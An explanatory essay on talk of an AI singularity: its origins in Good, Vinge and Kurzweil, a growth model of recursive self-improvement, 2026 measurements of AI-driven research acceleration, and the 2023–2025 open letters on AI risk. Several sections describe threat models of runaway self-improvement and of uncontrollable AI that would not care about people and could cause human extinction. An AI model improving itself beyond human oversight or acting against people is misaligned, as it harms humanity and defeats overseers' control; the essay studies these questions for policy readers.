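# Talk of an AI singularity and its effect on how policymakers and the press understand AI progress

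## What people mean by an AI singularity

An AI singularity is a supposed point after which AI-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. Writers on technology took the word from mathematics, where a quantity reaches a singularity when it grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, and from physics, where the singularity is the centre of a black hole. For decades, mostly science-fiction authors, futurists and a few researchers discussed the idea. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the idea spread to headlines, viral posts and legislative hearings, often as a claim that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway loop.

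People use "singularity" to mean at least four different things. Readers need to know which one a speaker meant before they can clearly answer whether a claim about it is true, whether it drew attention, or whether it changed policy. These three questions are also easy to confuse with one another.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good made the central argument for an AI singularity, without using the word, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good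 concluded, in his best-known remark, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Good's original passage adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay includes this condition, but Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book quotes the passage and stops just before it. Good also predicted that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. Whether such a machine would set off a runaway loop of machines designing better machines is a separate dispute.

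Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, but 2030 has not yet passed.

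Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that attains it, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected any of these to speed up progress sharply, and he argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that a mind running such experiments at much higher speed would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. After that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He named human extinction as one possibility.

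He also described how the singularity might fail to happen, which later retellings tend to omit. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers then believed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case engineers would build very powerful machines, but nothing would wake up and there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

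Kurzweil, an inventor, wrote the popular version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He held that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would therefore bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He conceded that growth would stay finite, and that its curve would look vertical only to people whose minds had not sped up with it. He expected many minds to speed up, because people would merge with their technology, in part through microscopic robots working among the neurons of the brain.

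Two dates from Kurzweil recur in the press, 2029 and 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that by the end of the 2020s computers will pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's, and a bet he made set the year at 2029. In his questions and answers on the book, he says that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review of the forecast by AI Impacts, finds it unclear why that figure should mark any particular event, or why the upheavals Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough to qualify. The objection seems right, because it is hard to say what anyone should look for in 2045, whereas one can check in 2029 whether a computer has passed a test. Kurzweil has also applied the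 billionfold figure to humans instead of machines. In a later statement, quoted in the news item *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he says that in 2045 humans will multiply their own intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

### Four senses of one word

The table sets out the four senses, with the writer closest to each.

| Sense | What would have to happen | Closest writer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement loop | AI systems design better AI systems, each round coming faster than the last | Good |
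| Passing human ability | Machines outdo people across intellectual work in general | Vinge |
| Prediction horizon | Existing ways of forecasting human affairs stop working | Vinge |
| Merger | People join their minds to machines and share in the greater intelligence | Kurzweil |

The writers who originated the idea of a singularity were already mixing its meanings. Vinge writes that superhuman intelligence is "the essence of the Singularity", then some pages later that the intellectual runaway is its essence. In four consecutive replies to questions, Kurzweil moves from humans merging with machines, to machines repeatedly redesigning themselves, to a horizon beyond which the future is hard to predict.

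Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to this in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2007). He distinguished three schools of thought: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. They support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong ones. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computing progress to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which the strong event horizon view denies. They also assume that progress will keep to its old curve after machines take over the research, which the strong intelligence explosion view denies. Kurzweil's dates depend on that kind of curve. Yudkowsky also complained that some people took the term to mean that some odd people expect something huge and unspecified to happen, a meaning he thought they picked up from blog posts about newspaper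 articles.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, pointed out that "singularity" refers both to the arrival of superintelligent machines, which many writers treat as a grave threat, and to the merger of people with machines, which its advocates treat as a triumph over disease and ageing. A lawmaker who hears that the singularity is coming may therefore not know whether the speaker is describing a danger or a benefit.

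The term is still used inconsistently. In *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a short memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) defines the singularity as the point where AI both surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself better than humans can. Two paragraphs later, the memo describes it as the threshold at which superintelligence emerges, and then as the event horizon around a black hole. In physics, the event horizon is the surface of a black hole and the singularity lies at its centre. The memo then advises lawmakers on the assumption that the singularity is "either underway or imminent", without specifying which of these meanings applies.

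The meanings of "AI singularity" are easier to distinguish with a hypothetical case in which an AI writes most of its developer's code, including the code for the next model, while people choose the research goals.

This company has part of a self-improvement loop, because its AI helps build the next AI. But in Kurzweil's summary of Good, machines design their successors "without human intervention", and people at this company still decide what to build. In an imagined conversation about almost the same situation in Kurzweil's book, a character named Molly remarks that machines already design machines, and Charles Darwin replies that human designers still guide them and that the loop closes once machines operate at human level. The share of code the AI writes is also a poor measure of speed. An explosion requires each generation to arrive sooner than the one before, and a company could automate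 nearly all its programming without that happening.

The AI may have surpassed humans in programming, but Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, which surely includes choosing a research goal. The company may prefer to make that choice itself even though the AI could do it well, so the case is not proof that the AI falls short, nor is it evidence that the AI has surpassed people in general.

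The case more clearly doesn't fit the horizon sense. Managers at the company may be uncertain about next year, as managers usually are, but nothing forces them to abandon their planning methods. Nobody has machinery in the brain, so the case doesn't fit Kurzweil's idea of merger either. Vinge's idea was looser, and he already counted a person with a doctorate and a good workstation as a kind of amplified intelligence. By that standard, an engineer who works all day with a coding AI has gone some way toward merger.

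The company therefore doesn't fully meet any of the four senses, and can best claim to have part of the loop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses "singularity" to mean something more gradual, and in that sense, one could say the company is already in one.

### Related terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, which matters when somebody announces that AGI has arrived. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) required behaviour at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. Some people would add the ability to act in the physical world. Sexton's memo reports that the economist Tyler Cowen thought OpenAI's o3 model qualified in April 2025, and that experts have no agreed standard.

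Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Vinge distinguished a "weak" form, roughly a human mind running very fast, from a "strong" form that differs in kind from a human mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed would produce even one human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

Recursive self-improvement means AI repeatedly helping to build more capable successors with little human direction. In an intelligence explosion, the rounds of improvement also keep getting faster. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* breaks the process into feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. Software improvements alone might be enough for an explosion, or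 AI might need to improve the chips and the factories as well.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A "fast" takeoff lasts days to months, and a "slow" one lasts years or decades. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a risk need not involve AI. Kurzweil's example of an existential threat that already existed in 2005 was an engineered virus in the hands of a terrorist.

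A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others, such as expecting superintelligence but no intelligence explosion. The National Science and Technology Council suggested in a footnote that machine intelligence might "continue to increase gradually even after surpassing human intelligence". People would then have much longer to adjust, though the machines might end up just as capable.

A person can also expect an explosion without expecting a catastrophe. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought an explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depends on building the ultraintelligent machine early. Even a good argument against an explosion leaves open whether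 machines will overtake people slowly.

### How talk reaches the press and government

A narrative is a story linking events, causes and an expected outcome, which people use to interpret new facts. Kurzweil tells one about a lake owner who sees lily pads covering less than 1 per cent of the water, goes away for a few weeks, and returns to find the whole surface covered and the fish dead. The pads had doubled seven times, multiplying 128-fold. Readers who absorb the story may take any small advance in AI as a sign that much larger ones are about to follow, though the story contains no evidence that AI grows the way lily pads do.

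Framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects over others. Eden complained about press articles illustrated with the face of the killer robot from the film *Terminator*. The picture emphasizes malice, whereas serious writers on AI risk mostly worry about machines that are indifferent to people.

Agenda-setting is the influence of press coverage on which issues people and politicians think are important, not on their opinions about those issues. An article that mocks the singularity may therefore still help to put it on the agenda. Policy attention is the hearings, speeches, bills and staff time that an issue receives. It does not include the rules that governments adopt, so a legislature can give an issue much attention without passing a law on it.

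### The 2016 report

Before 2022 officials mostly set the singularity aside, and the US government wrote down its reasons. In 2016 the White House held five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to its request for written comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces a selection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had been widely noticed, proposed research on keeping advanced systems under human oversight. The main professional bodies were more skeptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and blamed the popular media and prominent people from other fields for spreading the idea. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery also complained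 of "celebrity non-experts", and wrote that a technological singularity was decades away and might never come.

The National Science and Technology Council's report, published that October, describes the intelligence explosion accurately in a paragraph and concludes that concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also held that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities.

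The report is less settled on timing than that summary suggests. Its covering letter says machines are "very unlikely" to match or exceed human intelligence within twenty years (by 2036). Yet the report also cites a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level general AI by 2040 at 50 per cent or more. It calls those predictions highly uncertain and gives examples of past over-optimism, such as Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that computers would win at chess within a decade, which took forty years to come true.

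President Obama told *Wired* magazine that there was some prudence in watching for signs of general intelligence, and that a later generation could see it coming and work out what to do. MIRI, which had pressed for more attention to the danger, called the report "very promising" and welcomed its support for long-term research. Both responses make sense if general AI is decades away. The council's claim that the same policies would serve in either case also depends on that estimate, since long-term research is of limited use if a government has only a few years.

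## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the objections to it

The writers of the US government's 2016 report could leave the intelligence explosion for later because they expected general AI to be decades away. If AI speeds up the research that produces AI, an estimate like that may be far too long, and the gap between human-level AI and something well beyond it may be short too. Good's argument for an explosion takes only a few sentences, but it relies on five premises:

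1. AI can do AI research.
2. More research effort produces better AI.
3. The gains from better AI outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas.
4. No other input, such as computing power or time for experiments, holds the loop back.
5. The resulting ability quickly changes the world.

The argument requires all five premises to hold. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion only about 33 per cent. That figure is too low, because the premises are partly correlated. For example, an AI that could do all of AI research would probably also be good at saving scarce chips. Still, a person can think every premise likely and doubt the conclusion. Rejecting a premise also does not necessarily rule out much faster progress. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, AI research may still run several times faster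 than it did in 2020, but without runaway acceleration.

### AI as a researcher

AI research involves picking a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it on expensive chips, watching for faults and deciding what the result means. AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, now do much of the work in the middle steps. OpenAI's November study, *Research acceleration* (2026), examined how the company's own agents were changing its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but badly at some of the core engineering, failing 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI concluded that humans are still central to AI development.

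A sceptic can say that the jobs still left to humans are the ones that matter. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) argued that human researchers had conceived every major advance of the previous three years, and that no leading model had ever proposed a design its makers had not already supplied. On this view, AI speeds up researchers' work but doesn't start a loop of self-improvement.

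One of two replies is based on the trend in AI capabilities. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year. The figures come from the evaluation group METR. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities are also getting harder to measure.

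The other reply is that El Louadi's claim about originality is out of date. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. After that, it is hard to maintain that AI contributes nothing to new ideas. Results are easier to check in mathematics than in AI research, though. A computer can check a proof, but testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes chips and weeks.

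### Models that cannot change themselves

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney deny that AI would be improving itself even if it could do the research. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, a July 2026 reply to a remark by Altman, Riemer and Peter (2026) pointed out that a language model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour, so a model learns nothing permanent from what it does. Making a smarter one takes another training run, with new data that people have selected, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter grant that models now generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but say this always happens inside a process that people started.

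Critics are right that a model doesn't rewrite its own weights, but the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require it to. I. J. Good's machine designs another machine, which it can do without altering itself. The loop can run through successive training runs. One model writes the training code for the next, produces and filters its data, and grades its practice answers. The company then trains the new model, which has different weights and is somewhat better at these jobs, and gives it the same work on the model after that.

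Riemer and Peter's point about who starts the process is harder to dismiss. A company could automate the start of a training run at once, but deciding what to train and judging whether the result is an improvement are a large part of research, and while people do this work, the loop runs at their speed. This limit reflects how companies currently work, which outsiders can measure from year to year. It does not follow from how neural networks store what they have learned.

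El Louadi writes that experiments designed to make AI improve itself gave modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off. A self-improvement loop in which each round yields less than the last would eventually stall.

### When ideas get harder to find

In most fields the easy discoveries come first, and El Louadi believes this is happening in AI. He says annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The comparison is weaker than it looks because scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains on any such test must shrink as models approach the top, whatever is happening to AI in general. An explosion could also happen even if each advance takes more research effort than the last, provided that AI adds effort faster than the amount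 required grows.

So the question is one of quantity, and a simple growth model, of a kind that economists use for the production of ideas, makes it exact:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) (A C)^l

A is the quality of the AI software and dA/dt is how fast it improves. C is computing power, which stays fixed here so that any explosion has to come from software alone. A times C stands for research effort, because a company that doubles either its chips or the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers.

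The exponent l measures the return to research effort. If l = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If l = 0.5, it multiplies the rate by only 1.41, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b = 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement in the software. If b = 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles in quality.

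Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software:

(1/A) dA/dt = C^l A^(l−b)

Since C doesn't change, the growth rate is proportional to A^(l−b). Better software increases research effort, which raises the growth rate through l, but it also means researchers have used up the easier ideas, which lowers the rate through b. Progress accelerates only if l exceeds b. If they are equal, software improves by a steady percentage forever, which is fast but not an explosion.

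Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(l−b). If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 6/2^(l−b) months, which is shorter if l is greater than b and longer if l is less than b.

| l − b | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 19.8 months | Diverges after about 20 months |
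| 0.1 | 0.93 times as long | 3.7 years | Diverges after about 7.5 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 10.1 years | Keeps slowing; no explosion |

In the top row, the first doubling takes 6 months, the next 4.2, then 3, then 2.1. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months, at which point A becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity. No software can be infinitely good, so the equation presumably stops describing reality some time before then.

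The other two rows start out much alike. The second doubling takes 5.6 months when l − b is 0.1 and 6.9 months when it is −0.2. Only the first case is heading for an explosion, but nobody measures AI progress finely enough to tell the two apart after two doublings.

### Published estimates, and what the model leaves out

Researchers usually report the ratio of l to b, which they call r, so the threshold is r = 1. They estimate r from historical data by dividing the number of times software efficiency doubled over some period by the number of times research effort doubled. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

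Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reviewed such evidence for the research group Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome the diminishing returns. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) gave a middle estimate of 1.2 for r, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought full automation of AI research would be about 60 per cent likely to compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20 per cent likely to compress more than ten. Estimates for particular programs differ. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r at roughly 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish.

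All three rows of the table are therefore plausible. An r of 1.2 with b at 0.5 gives the middle row, and an r of 0.8 with b at 1 gives the bottom one. The top row needs something like l = 0.8 and b = 0.3, which makes r about 2.7, high but still within Davidson and Houlden's range. Existing estimates of r are too uncertain to justify confidence that the loop will explode or that it can't.

The model also omits a good deal. It assumes that AI already does all the research. It has no upper limit, although any given task must require some minimum amount of computation. It treats l and b as constants, although ideas could suddenly get much harder to find, or a new method could make them easier to find for a while. It also measures software quality on a single scale. Riemer and Peter object to this because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so there is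 no single scale on which machines could surpass us. This objection has some force against talk of "surpassing human intelligence", but the loop only requires AI to keep getting better at AI research, whether or not it can do what a child can.

The assumption that C is fixed also matters, and it makes an explosion less likely, because companies keep buying chips. In the bottom row, where l = 0.8 and b = 1, software progress would slow if C stayed fixed. If computing power doubled every two years, however, software could keep doubling every six months indefinitely, because the extra chips would make up for the harder ideas. There would be no explosion, but A would still grow a thousandfold every five years.

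*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) objects more broadly to research on existential risk from AI. Its review of 81 peer-reviewed papers found bold claims with little support, including growth models that simply assume accelerating progress, and little attention to infrastructure, companies or politics. The search for papers took place in September 2024, too early to include the estimates by Eth, Davidson and Houlden. Those estimates partly answer the objection, since they at least rest on data. But the objection about infrastructure still holds, because the equation uses a single variable, C, to represent chip factories, power stations and the people who decide how to use them.

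### Chips, experiments and human reviewers

Probably the best reason to doubt a purely software explosion is that AI researchers would have to share one set of chips. A company with a million of them would need chips both to run them and to test their ideas. If testing is the bottleneck, adding researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips. Training time is a related problem. In the top row of the table, the sixth doubling takes about a month, but training a large model from scratch takes several months.

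Eth and Davidson thought there might be ways round both problems. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, and they can update an existing model without training a new one. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Whether that is enough depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of the analysis, a laboratory could substitute researchers for computing power fairly easily. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter at the frontier, it needed both together. The first result makes an explosion more plausible and the second makes it less so, but data from only four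 companies are unlikely to show which is right.

People can also be a bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers originally spent half their time on such work, even infinitely fast coding could at most double their output. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar problem in ordinary software companies, where agents produce code faster and the next delay is waiting for people to review it.

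Proponents usually reply that AI can take over the reviewing as well. Each job it takes over raises the limit, so this year's bottleneck may be gone next year. But this reply holds only if AI takes over every slow job. If one-tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast.

### From ability to change in the world

One objection is that even if the first four premises hold and a company has superintelligent software, most people's lives could stay much the same for a long time. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, and *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will follow the same course. A drug designed by such software would still have to go through trials, factories would still take years to build, and hospitals and courts would still change their habits slowly.

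Believers answer that a superintelligence would work on the obstacles. It could run the factories, design smaller trials and do the work of firms that were slow to adopt it. They may be right, but they explain the speed of the transformation by assuming an ability nobody has seen. A better answer is that some abilities have effects without anyone adopting them. Williams mentions that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software in 2026. An attacker can use such flaws without waiting for hospitals to change how they work. So slow adoption is more likely to delay the benefits of advanced AI than its dangers.

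### What the companies measured in late 2026

People had to argue about the loop from theory until the second half of 2026, when measurements became available. Those measurements support different conclusions.

The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test results, chips, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building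 AI* (2026) adds that the team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 is barely an acceleration. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

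Another difficulty, which would remain even if the figure were exact, is that progress can speed up for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that began around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models. Human researchers devised the method these models use, which is to work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025.

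Even the part of the speedup that AI did cause doesn't settle whether l exceeds b. Research gets faster when AI takes over half the work in a laboratory, even if ideas are getting harder to find too quickly for an explosion. A doubling of speed is good evidence that AI can do AI research and that the research produces useful results, but showing an explosion would require the speed to keep rising after AI had taken over nearly all the work.

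The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that the current speed-up, roughly twofold, was several months ahead of the schedule in the scenario *AI 2027*, and that on a naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR was more restrained. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

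Google DeepMind reported the opposite about itself. The first finding on automated research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration", and the second is that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved.

Then, on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Readers of the two statements might think that the company had changed its mind in six weeks.

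It probably hadn't, or not by as much as the words suggest. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models, which is compatible with the October finding that humans remain involved. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not say the loop runs by itself, and that he said Google would keep human oversight. Part of his evidence was the release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they don't count as four rounds of the loop. The October report is better evidence because the company was looking for an effect and found no significant one, but it is older, and things may have changed since.

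METR's finding and DeepMind's can both be true, since they concern different companies. If both are true, the speed-up isn't yet industry-wide.

### Forecasts and the record of forecasters

By then some experts had shortened their forecasts. On 19 November the military news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), and Nextgov, a site read by US federal technology staff, republished it. According to the headline, experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". The summary line below gives the reason: AI is speeding up research and "potentially creating a runaway loop". An official who read no further would have seen the third and fourth premises presented as almost settled. "As soon as" also gives only the early end of a range, so someone who thinks superintelligence possible in 2027 may still not expect it until 2035.

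A change of mind among experts is some evidence, because forecasters who expected slow AI progress have recently done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and a reader who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Williams gives an example from 2022, when a group of superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and an AI did so in July 2025.

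That record concerns how fast AI passes tests. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that progress is about to stop, but it is a weaker guide to an intelligence explosion, on which no forecaster has a record because none has happened.

### Direction and speed

Williams sorts these disputes by dividing what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research and so speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and that such systems will transform the world very soon after. Each claim combines a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale. Williams is a sceptic, partly because he thinks expecting the largest and fastest transformation in history requires extraordinary evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale, suggesting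 that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven, and change more gradual. He adds that none of these arguments is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the other side may be right.

Most of the objections above fit that description, since scarce chips, human reviewers, slow hospitals and harder ideas are all reasons for delay. Riemer and Peter are an exception because they deny that AI is on course to surpass people in any sense. That is hard to reconcile with AI that does a growing share of the research into its own successors, whether or not one calls this surpassing people.

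The distinction matters in government because an audience persuaded about the speed of AI progress can easily think it has been persuaded about the direction. A witness who convinces a committee that there will be no explosion next year has not given it a reason to expect AI to stay as it is. In all three rows of the table, software gets a thousand times better. A legislature that took three years to pass a law would finish more than a year after software reached that level in the first row, about eight months before in the second, and seven years before in the third.

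## The open letters on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

The intelligence explosion plays almost no part in the documents that first put AI risk in front of many politicians. Between March 2023 and October 2025, two American nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, collected signatures for three public statements. Eliezer Yudkowsky also wrote an article for *TIME* magazine that went much further than the first statement. All four texts warn that people could lose control of AI or die out because of it, but none relies on an explosion to make its case. An official could therefore accept these warnings while rejecting the argument for an explosion, and a critic who refuted that argument would still need to address the warnings.

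### The call for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. Companies could keep selling their existing systems.

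Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image-generating models. The total later reached 31,810. Some early names were false because the letter leaked on social media before the institute was ready, and people maliciously added other people's names. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the text in consultation with experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign, and not all of them agreed with everything in it. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many informed people were worried, but weaker evidence of what worried them.

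In footnotes, the institute cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper describing early experiments with the model to support the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". For the claim of profound risks, it cited twelve works, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a study of which jobs language models might affect, and a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Gebru did not support the campaign, and she and her co-authors answered the letter with a statement asking for attention to concrete harms in the present, as Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues recount in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024).

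The letter's text has the same mixture of concerns as its footnotes. It raises propaganda and lost jobs, then asks whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", without explaining how such minds would come about. It argues that a pause is urgent because companies are racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand or reliably control. If that is right, the next model might be dangerous without its makers knowing beforehand, which is a reason to pause whether or not AI can speed up its own development.

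### Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*

Yudkowsky did not sign. In his article of 29 March, he wrote that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He offered no measurements, but argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that one that did not care would have uses for the matter they are made of. He compared it to an alien civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed. This comparison is about how fast the finished machine thinks, and would hold even if humans had designed every part of it.

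Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quotes Yudkowsky's proposal that governments shut down all the large clusters of AI chips, with no exceptions for their own militaries, and track every such chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The headline is harsh but has some basis, since Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear exchange. It leaves out that he did so because he expected AI to kill everybody and a nuclear war to leave survivors. Readers who see only the headline can't tell that the dispute is about whether AI would kill everybody.

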